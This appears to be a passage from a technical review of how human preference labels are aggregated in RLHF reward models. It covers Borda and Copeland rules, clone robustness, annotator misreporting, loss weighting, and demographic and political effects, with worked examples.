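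Training on one demographic group at a time mattered less than changing how the ratings were merged. Switching from majority vote to keeping every rating changed toxicity scores by 0.084, while models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

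Black and conservative participants were more likely than White and liberal ones to call a response emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. This may be because ratings from people who are satisfied with the existing responses change a model less. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so someone's gender or politics is a poor guide to how they would rate a response.

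All the prompts concerned gender, one uncensored model wrote all the responses, and only 19% of participants placed themselves on the conservative side. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time. This agreement is adequate for large effects, such as the gap between keeping every rating and requiring full consensus, but less reassuring for a difference of 0.035.

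### When several answers are acceptable

All these methods assume that annotators disagree about which answer is right or best. Sometimes a single annotator would accept more than one. For example, an annotator might accept either of two dates for Malaysia's independence: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If the annotator has to choose one answer, the data won't record that the other was also acceptable.

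In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each of three responses to a prompt separately. The study covered 107 prompts based on local online discussions, with three participants per prompt. In 79% of prompts, at least two of the three responses won majority approval, so a rule that keeps one winner would discard an answer that most participants who judged it accepted. The responses in third position reached a majority in 73 prompts but were the single winner in only 14.

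Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses, close to the 79% observed. The figure therefore shows that people were permissive, but with three raters per prompt it can't show much about which answers have stable support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some losing answers reflected a coherent local view. Still, asking people to approve or reject each response records information that a forced choice loses, and it costs little more to collect.

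Recruiting more annotators does not help if they never see the answers that people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries, using everyday prompts with responses that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the human preferences. When a model generated four candidate answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets of four included one that reflected traditional values, so an annotator who wants such an answer usually can't vote for it.

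Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised that share to 60%. In another test, models trained on the independently generated answers hardly learned any of four target values, while those trained on the deliberately varied ones beat the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows how the choice of answers affects what a model can learn, not how people would have voted. Community Alignment uses varied candidates for this reason. It includes 2,582 prompts that were each labelled by at least ten people, so researchers can apply different merging methods to the same real disagreements.

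### One judge model as a repeated voter

Language models can also do the labelling. A judge model costs much less than a person, doesn't get tired and applies the same instructions to every item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined people and models to curate preference data, describes an earlier method that uses a model instead of human annotators to label the pairs and keeps only the high-confidence labels.

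A model that labels 100,000 comparisons still counts as only one voter. Suppose 60% of people find jokes of a certain kind harmless. Ten thousand labels from randomly chosen people would contain about 6,000 votes for "harmless" and 4,000 against. A judge model that leans toward the majority's view and always gives its most probable answer would label all 10,000 "harmless", as if a majority vote had decided every joke, though no vote took place. If the judge leans the other way, every label would match the minority's view.

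Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. For $n$ judges whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the average is as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and adding more can never raise the figure above 2. The similarity between the 21 models' answers suggests that the correlation on questions of value could be high. This is indirect evidence, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured what the models wrote by default and not which answers they would prefer as judges. Their GPT-4o judge picked out the response that better fitted a named value with 80–91% accuracy, so a judge can recognise views that models seldom express. A developer could use that ability by asking the judge what share of people would object to a joke, then checking its estimates against a human sample.

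Whether relying on a single judge is a problem depends on why the labels count. If annotators only extend the designers' own judgment, as in the first of Coyne's three models, then the designers want a single consistent judge that follows their instructions. But that judge cannot represent the public, however many labels it produces. It can also carry one annotator pool's preferences into later models, since it learned from earlier annotators.

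Outsiders have little information about how much of the labelling is now done by models. *Decoding Alignment* found details about how annotators were recruited and screened for InstructGPT, but no further information for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of labels from each person and each judge model, along with the judge's instructions. Without this breakdown, a reported "one million preference labels" could have come from a million people or a single model.

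## Fitting a reward model to pooled preferences

After collecting the labels, the developer pools them and fits a reward model. The pooled data usually record which response won each comparison but not who chose it, so a single set of scores must represent people who disagree. Under idealised conditions, training with the standard loss ranks responses exactly as the Borda voting rule would.

### What the Bradley–Terry loss assumes

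The Bradley–Terry loss starts from a formula for the chance that someone prefers response $a$ to response $b$:

$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward model's score for $a$. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

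*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator received, if some were judging helpfulness and others safety.

### Why the fit follows the Borda rule

Dividing a response's Borda score, the number of rivals it beats across all voters, by the number of voters gives

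$$\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

where $P(a \succ c)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by this number. They assume that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that there are enough labels to know each share exactly, and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. The survey by Halpern and colleagues contains a short proof, which in slightly simplified form runs as follows:

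1. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is $-\sum_{a \neq b} P(a \succ b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$.
2. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to every score is zero. For the score of $a$, the slope is $\sum_{c \neq a}\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) - P(a \succ c)\big]$.
3. Setting this to zero gives $\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r(a)-r(c))$. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for each response.
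4. Add $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides, as if $a$ had also tied with itself. The right side becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ runs over all the responses. This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with $t$.
5. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the other way round.

If one response wins all its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as its score grows and has no minimum. Adding a small penalty on squared scores fixes this. The penalty adds a multiple of $r(a)$ to the right side in step 3, so that side still rises with $r(a)$ and the order is still Borda's.

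Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. In a tournament, it is reasonable to assume each player has one true strength. The equation holds even if that assumption is false, so the same calculation also works as a voting rule.

### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates the result with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda scores are:

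- red: 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7
- blue: 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6
- green: 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2

Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first. Solving the equations in step 3 for these votes gives scores of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, which imply the following preferences:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Chance in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
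| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

With only two responses, the fitted chance that one is preferred equals the share of labels that prefer it. With three, the model matches each colour's total number of wins but can get individual pairs wrong. Here it reverses the comparison between red and blue, because red won every comparison with green, which makes up for its loss to blue.

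Blue is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. An and Du list failing to select such an option among the known defects that reward models inherit from the Borda rule, and *Jackpot!* calls red's victory counterintuitive. One argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people out of five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, so it tends to pick compromises and mark down polarising responses. The usual criticism is that it also rewards blandness, so a chatbot trained this way might prefer an answer everyone finds tolerable to one most people find excellent.

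### Taking a majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues point out that if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, the rule changes to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in head-to-head majority votes. The proof is the same, except that every share $P$ is now 0 or 1, so adding up an option's shares counts its majority wins. Blue comes first with two wins, followed by red with one and green with none.

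Copeland's rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it ignores the size of each majority. Suppose 100 people rank ten responses. 51 of them rank response X first and response Y second, while the other 49 rank Y first and X last. X beats all nine rivals by 51 to 49, so it wins under Copeland's rule. Y wins easily under the Borda rule, averaging 8.49 points to X's 4.59. If the 49 are a minority that a bad answer would hurt, the Borda rule protects them much better.

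Small panels give results in between. Suppose a large population splits the way the five people do, and a developer takes the majority vote of a random panel for each comparison. With one annotator per comparison, the data reproduce the 60/40 splits and red wins. With panels of three, the majority's share rises from 60% to 65%, and red still leads blue by 1.35 expected wins to 1.30. With panels of five, it rises to 68%, and blue leads by 1.37 to 1.32. A developer who hires more annotators per item to reduce noise can therefore change which answer wins, even if nobody's opinion changes.

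### Near-copies of an answer

The Borda rule also depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose the list of colours includes a second, slightly worse blue that everyone ranks just below the first.

| | Borda, three colours | Borda, with the near-copy | Copeland, three colours | Copeland, with the near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **7** | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 6 | **11** | **2** | **3** |
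| Near-copy of blue | – | 6 | – | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Blue now wins under the Borda rule. It gains five points because all five people prefer it to the copy, while red gains two. In the fitted model, the chance that red beats blue falls from 58% to 39%, although two of the five people prefer red to blue in both cases.

If people chose evenly between any two versions of blue, blue would need three extra copies to overtake red. A language model can easily produce that many, since it can paraphrase an answer endlessly. Halpern and colleagues note that a model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers that differ in wording, order or length. The number of paraphrases in the sample can then decide the outcome, much as the number of copies of a web page can before deduplication.

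Copeland's rule gives the same winner here with or without the copy, but copies can affect its results too. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every extra copy of B gives A another win.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn the complaint into a formal requirement. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has only two small effects:

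- the new response and the one it resembles get scores within $\delta$ of each other
- no existing response's score changes by more than $\delta$.

They apply the requirement only when the data match the population's true preferences, because otherwise extra comparisons can supply useful information. They prove that the standard fit does not meet the requirement.

They also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, the standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions that mentioned romance. After they added near-copies, descriptions that mentioned art got the highest. They chose the prompt and the simulated annotators to show the problem, so the experiment demonstrates that it can happen with text and neural networks but, as they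 acknowledge, not how often it does.

### Weighting responses by uniqueness

Their remedy gives each response a weight $w$ equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. It multiplies the loss on a comparison between $a$ and $b$ by $w(a)\,w(b)$. In their example, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third response splits that response's region between the two, and their weights total 0.42. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

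Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. It ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. In the colour example, red and green might each have a weight of one third, and the two versions of blue one sixth each. If people choose between the two blues at random, red scores 0.63 and each blue 0.57, the same as before the copy existed. (These figures count half a win for each response against itself.)

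The proof assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as a response changes, so that people split about evenly when comparing near-copies. In the table above, everyone preferred the original to the copy. With the same weights, blue then scores 0.65 and still beats red. Preferences this lopsided could occur with real text, since annotators might consistently reject a copy with one glaring typo, however close it is to the original by other measures.

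The larger open question is how to measure distance. Procaccia and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings, as in semantic deduplication. "You can take these two medicines together" and "You cannot take these two medicines together" may have similar embeddings, though following the wrong one could be fatal. The same advice in English and Malay might be further apart. With a coarse measure, ten different arguments for one view can end up sharing the weight of a single argument. The weights also depend on the boundaries of the response space, for which Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in their main experiment. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces detecting duplicates with specifying when two responses count as close. That seems an improvement, because the developer has to write the specification down, but the developer is still choosing whose answers count as different.

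### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda rule, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. In the original colour example, the three people who want blue can make it win by claiming to prefer green to red. Each false claim moves one point from red to green. If two of them do this, blue wins with 6 points to red's 5 and green's 4.

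In a labelling interface, they would only have to choose green whenever they see red and green together. They never lie about blue, so an auditor who checks the comparisons between red and blue would find nothing wrong.

The outcome is worse if both sides misreport their preferences. Suppose all three blue supporters lie, and the two red supporters respond by ranking green first because they prefer green to blue. The scores are then green 7, blue 6 and red 2, so green wins, although all five people actually prefer red to green.

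The lies only work for people who can guess how others will vote and who supply a sizeable share of the labels. A contractor who labels random pairs and never sees the trained model has little chance of succeeding and little reason to try. A company that learns from its users' feedback is more vulnerable to this, because an organised group of users can agree on a strategy and watch the results. Switching to another deterministic voting rule would not remove the problem. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every such rule that can elect any of three or more options either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot.

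### Strong preferences and the Pell Grant

A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

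Suppose better-off users make up 80% of all users and each lose 1 unit of usefulness when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average usefulness by 3.2 units. But with only two possible answers, the Borda and Copeland rules both choose the one the majority prefers, which omits the grant, and the fitted score of the answer that mentions it is 1.39 lower than that of the answer that doesn't.

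The next stage of training can widen the gap. Halpern and colleagues show that, under the usual objective, the ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows the reward. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time, the trained model mentions it 20% of the time at $\beta = 1$, which matches the split among users, and 1.5% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

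Adding more options doesn't remove the limit on how much a strong preference can count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score, expressed as the average share of comparisons it wins, equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. The 20% can therefore add at most 0.2 to any response's score, however much they need it. The same limit applies to people with extreme wishes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

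In the colour example, blue could be the majority's favourite and have the highest average value, and still not come first in the Bradley–Terry fit. Suppose its three supporters value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, while the other two people value red at 2, green at 1 and blue at 0. The averages are 6 for blue, 1.4 for red and 0.4 for green. In every pair of colours, the majority also prefers the one with the higher average, but the fit ranks red first.

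A better loss cannot fully solve this, because the labels lack the necessary information. If poorer students gained 2 units from the grant information instead of 20, they would still choose the same answers, but mentioning the grant would lower average usefulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Bradley–Terry fit recovers the order if people's deviations from the average have the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. That is plausible for careless clicking but not for the grant, where people disagree about one kind of answer and the disagreement varies with income.

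Halpern and colleagues also bound the possible loss when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with sharpness $\eta$, where a higher $\eta$ means more decisive choices. With utilities between 0 and 1, the best policy's average utility can exceed the Borda winner's by a factor that, in the worst case, grows at least as fast as $\eta$ and at most as fast as $\eta^2$. For any method that gets one comparison per person, the worst-case factor is at least about $\eta/2$. Typical losses could be much smaller.

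### When everyone agrees and the model does not

When each response has its own free score, the fit always respects unanimity, because if everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ has the higher Borda score. Real reward models calculate every score from shared parameters, which can break this guarantee.

Suppose a reward model sees only an answer's length and whether it has a friendly opening, and adds up a fixed amount for each. Of the annotators, 80% like long answers and value a friendly opening as much as 100 extra words. The other 20% only want answers to be short. They compare three answers:

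| Answer | Length | Friendly opening | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 words | Yes | 1.94 |
| Second | 200 words | Yes | 0.97 |
| Third | 100 words | No | 0 |

The larger group prefers the longer answer in every pair, and the smaller group prefers the shorter one, so every comparison splits 80 to 20. The best fit puts equal gaps of 0.97 points between the three scores. The first and second answers differ only in length, so 100 extra words add 0.97 points. The second and third also differ by 100 words, which accounts for the whole gap between them, so the friendly opening gets zero weight. The larger group cares about the opening, but the labels record only which answer won, and the difference in length already explains that.

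The model now scores two new answers. The first has 200 words and no friendly opening, and the second has 190 words and a friendly opening. The larger group prefers the second because its members value the friendly opening more than ten extra words. The smaller group prefers the second because it is shorter. Although everyone prefers the second answer, the model scores it about 0.1 lower than the first.

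Adding the unanimous pair to the data, with its label, does not always help. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* constructs a case with six responses in which annotators have compared every pair, and the fitted linear model still reverses a preference they all share. The two responses in that pair are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the disputed comparisons between very different responses largely determine the fit. The result holds for a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry. Taking majority votes first does not solve the problem. The paper proves that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can fail unanimity, because it treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as one of 100 to 0.

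*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) likens disagreement to a limited budget for score differences. When people disagree, a large gap between two scores adds a large loss for everyone who disagrees with the ranking. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, have the most influence on how the fit allocates this budget.

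They then proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer, any fixed width of two or more and suitable limits on its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind language models. For each size of model, they construct a dataset on which it fails, and the datasets grow with the model. The construction uses four responses for a polynomial of degree 1 and 112 for one of degree 10. A large enough network might therefore have no trouble with a given dataset.

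This failure requires unanimity, which is rare among thousands of annotators. But Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly interested in training on written principles, where each principle acts as a voter. If the only principles are helpfulness and low toxicity, unanimous comparisons are common, and a violation means that the reward model scores a response above one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

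### Balanced coverage of the response space

Hollender and Kraiczy also show how better data can restore the guarantee. They represent each comparison as an arrow from one response's embedding to the other's. With a linear reward model and voters whose preferences are also linear, they prove that the fit respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses nobody has compared, if two conditions hold:

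- the arrows point in all directions equally often
- all the arrows have the same length.

The proof also requires at least two voters with different preferences and a convex loss that never falls as errors grow. A linear reward model can be represented by the direction in which its score rises fastest. With perfectly balanced data, turning this direction towards a voter's own always lowers that voter's loss. If the model misranked a pair on which all voters agree, the developer could turn its direction closer to every voter's at once and lower every voter's loss, so the model could not have been the best fit.

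In the friendly-opening example, annotators compared only three pairs, and longer answers came with an opening. Balanced data would have included many pairs of answers with equal length but different openings, and the model would have learned that some people value the opening and nobody minds it.

An earlier abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* stated that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees" in general. The November 2026 version narrows this claim in two ways. Uniform directions are not enough if lengths vary with direction, and even with equal lengths the fit can contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the second failure is a defect. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% another, many developers would prefer a compromise to strict majority rule, which would give the 51% everything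 and would flip the result if two people in a hundred changed sides.

A developer can easily make the arrows equal in length by rescaling each one before calculating the loss. Making their directions uniform is much harder, because embeddings often have thousands of dimensions and sensible answers to a prompt probably differ along only a few of them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking which directions dominate the data, then reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. But whether directions are uniform depends on the embedding, so this remedy depends on the same choice of geometry as the uniqueness weights. Many reward models also change their embeddings during training, which the theorem does not cover.

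### How far the theorem applies to real reward models

The Borda result describes an ideal fit, and practice differs from it. Developers usually generate fresh responses for each comparison, so most responses appear in the data only once. The reward model therefore estimates a response's score from labels on similar responses, and its Borda score in effect compares it with whatever the developer sampled for similar prompts. Each label counts as a separate vote, so annotators who label more comparisons again have more influence.

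The winner also depends on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose they compare blue with red and blue with green but never red with green. Each fitted probability then matches its label share exactly, and blue leads both rivals by 0.41. Adding the red-green pair makes red win. A developer who drops "easy" pairs because everyone agrees on them would remove the comparison that put red ahead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data, where they knew everybody's preferences. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an option at its number. From 0.8 upwards, an option was worth twice its number in half the comparisons and zero in the other half, so its average value was still its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda rule and departed from the averages. The Borda formula ranks the option 1.0, which has the highest average value,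 below every option between 0.45 and 0.8.

They also trained language-model-based reward models on Anthropic's public data, in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe refusal on prompts designed to get around safety training, and how well it predicted which of two ordinary answers people found more helpful.

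| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two on both measures. That fits the Borda account, but many other ways of combining the labels would also give a result in between, so the experiment doesn't identify which rule pooling follows.

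It also suggests a way to detect such compromises. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a variant that predicts a mean and a spread for each response instead of one score. The response itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the pooled labels. An auditor who doesn't know how a dataset was made could take a low figure as a sign that it mixes people or instructions that disagree. The figure can't show whether the people or the instructions disagree, and careless labelling could also lower it.

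*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, has the same problem because it fits the same kind of score differences inside the language model.

The Borda rule is therefore a reasonable first guess for a flexible reward model trained on individual labels, and Copeland's rule for one trained on the majority votes of large panels. A developer can check the guess by having a group of people rank the same several responses to each of a few hundred prompts. On prompts where the Borda winner, the Copeland winner and the response with the highest average rating differ, the reward model's top choice would show which rule it most closely follows.

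## Testing whose data moved the model

Mixture shares, loss weights and label counts are all nominal weights. Finding a group's effective weight requires changing or removing its data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Nominal and effective weights can differ widely, and the best-documented reason is that loss weights can lose their effect as training goes on.

### When loss weights fade

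Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 training pictures of each. They reduced the loss on one class by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. In a replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), the effect disappeared after about 230 passes.

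By then the networks classified every training picture correctly. A simplified example shows why this matters. Put one cat at position 0 on a line and one dog at position 1. The model chooses a boundary $b$ between them and a steepness $s$, which sets how fast its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. If the cat has weight $w$, the loss is roughly

$$w\,e^{-sb} + e^{-s(1-b)}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad b = \frac12 + \frac{\ln w}{2s}$$

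With $w = 10$, the best boundary is at 0.73 when the steepness $s$ is 5, 0.52 when it is 50, and 0.502 when it is 500. Both animals are already on the right side of the boundary, so a steeper curve always lowers the loss and training keeps raising $s$. As $s$ rises, the boundary drifts back to the midpoint, where it would have been without weights.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, stops the steepness from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the loss weights' effect. How much a loss weight counts then depends on the strength of the penalty, though developers usually set the two for unrelated reasons. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit steepness and did not help. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, did help, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Removing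 some of one class's pictures also changed the results, so sampling is a more reliable way to set influence than weighting the loss when a model can fit its data perfectly.

### Whether weights fade in language models

Loss weights lose their effect only if the model can fit every example, which it can't do when the same prompt has contradictory answers. Suppose 80% of documents answer a question "0" and 20% answer it "1", and the developer gives the minority's documents a loss weight of 4. The loss is then lowest when the model gives "0" a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2), or 50%, and further training doesn't change this. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove more generally for linear models that the weights determine the solution when no boundary can separate the examples. If a boundary can separate them, the weights affect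 only how fast training approaches the solution.

Disagreement in the data does not always preserve the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the pictures the wrong label, and the weights still had little effect because the network could memorise each mislabelled picture. A language model that goes over a small dataset often enough could also memorise its documents, since most are unique. In a single pass, the model has to predict each document before training on it, so it can't lower its loss by memorising. The weights' effect therefore seems unlikely to fade in one-pass pretraining, but this is inferred from theory and not from an experiment. Fine-tuning usually involves more repetition. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, the results under extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Developers normally stop after three or four passes, when the weights should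 still matter.

The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, seven eighths general knowledge and one eighth mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on mathematics raised the final score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Loss weights can therefore still matter a great deal at the end of pretraining. But these are mostly single runs, and mathematics does not contradict general knowledge the way one opinion contradicts another.

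The order of the training data can matter more than the weights. A model trained on all the knowledge data first and the mathematics last scored 36.6% on GSM8K, while the same model trained in the reverse order scored 0.8%. Mathematics had the same nominal weight both times, so an auditor needs to know the order of the data as well as the shares.

### Political leanings in data and models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of documents from six open training datasets by political leaning. Most had no clear leaning. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

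| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.46 |

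In a test on news articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances of datasets and models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. A dataset's stance was the number of documents supporting a policy minus the number opposing it, divided by their sum. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to every version. The correlation between dataset and model stances averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with its training data.

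Each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only eight issues. For Falcon 2 it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and for Pythia it was 0.66, with an interval that includes zero. The issues also aren't independent, because positions on welfare, migration and the environment tend to go together. If a dataset and a model both lean left on most issues, that shared tendency can produce a high correlation. Correlation also doesn't measure the strength of the stances, so a model whose views were all half as strong as those in its data would still have a correlation of 1.

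The figure can't show which data a model's views came from. The stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the other dataset at 0.71 or more, even if it never trained on it. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association, not a cause. Training experiments, such as the one by Waight and colleagues with Chinese state-media articles, are better evidence that political text changes a model's answers.

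### Large groups that models match poorly

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested whether models match larger groups of annotators better than smaller ones, using four small language models and the annotators of a dataset of offensive comments. For each model, they collected the cases where it chose a label that no annotator had chosen, and built a profile from how unusual those choices were. They ranked the annotators by how closely their own profiles resembled the model's. If background made no difference, about a quarter of each group would be in the closest quarter of annotators. For men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the largest group with 169 members, the figure was 21–22% when the model's profile came from three other datasets. For women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, it was about 29%.

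They conclude that recruiting more people from a group is not enough to align a model with it. The evidence for this is weak. A share of 21.5% is about 36 of 169 people instead of the expected 42, and a random sample of that size could easily be off by that much. The figures were almost identical for all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but this may only mean that the measure hardly depends on the model. When the profile came from the same dataset as the annotators, the group's figure ranged from 13% to 27%. More importantly, the models were ready-made and had not learned from these annotators' labels, so the study can't show what more labels from the group would do. For developers who use a ready-made model as a judge, the study is better read as a warning that a well-balanced annotator pool is no evidence that the judge agrees with the people in it.

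The number of labels per item can also make a model look less accurate for one group than for another when it is equally accurate for both. Suppose two groups are each split evenly on whether each comment is offensive, and a model correctly predicts 50% for both. If ten people from the first group label each comment, the observed share who call it offensive differs from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. If one person from the second group labels each comment, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, so the model appears to be off by 50 points every time.

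Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) checked for this effect in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They had 23 models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared the results with each demographic group's ratings. The models generally matched White annotators better than Black annotators. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.089 for models with only pretraining and 0.047 for models also trained to follow instructions. They then recalculated the gaps using one random label per group for each text. Most of the gaps for pretrained models shrank, and a few reversed. The racial gaps for instruction-following models shrank too, but every one of these models still matched White annotators better, so the direction of those gaps is fairly well established even though their size is uncertain.

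### Retraining without a group

The most direct test is to train the model again without a group's data. Wojtowicz and colleagues define the effect of person or group $n$ on person $m$ as

$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\hat\theta) - U_m(\hat\theta_{-n})$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on everyone's data, $\hat\theta_{-n}$ is the model trained without $n$'s data, and $U_m$ is how much $m$ benefits from a model, calculated from the model's "impact". The impact is how much more the model's choices favour each feature of a response than random choices would, averaged over the queries the model receives in use.

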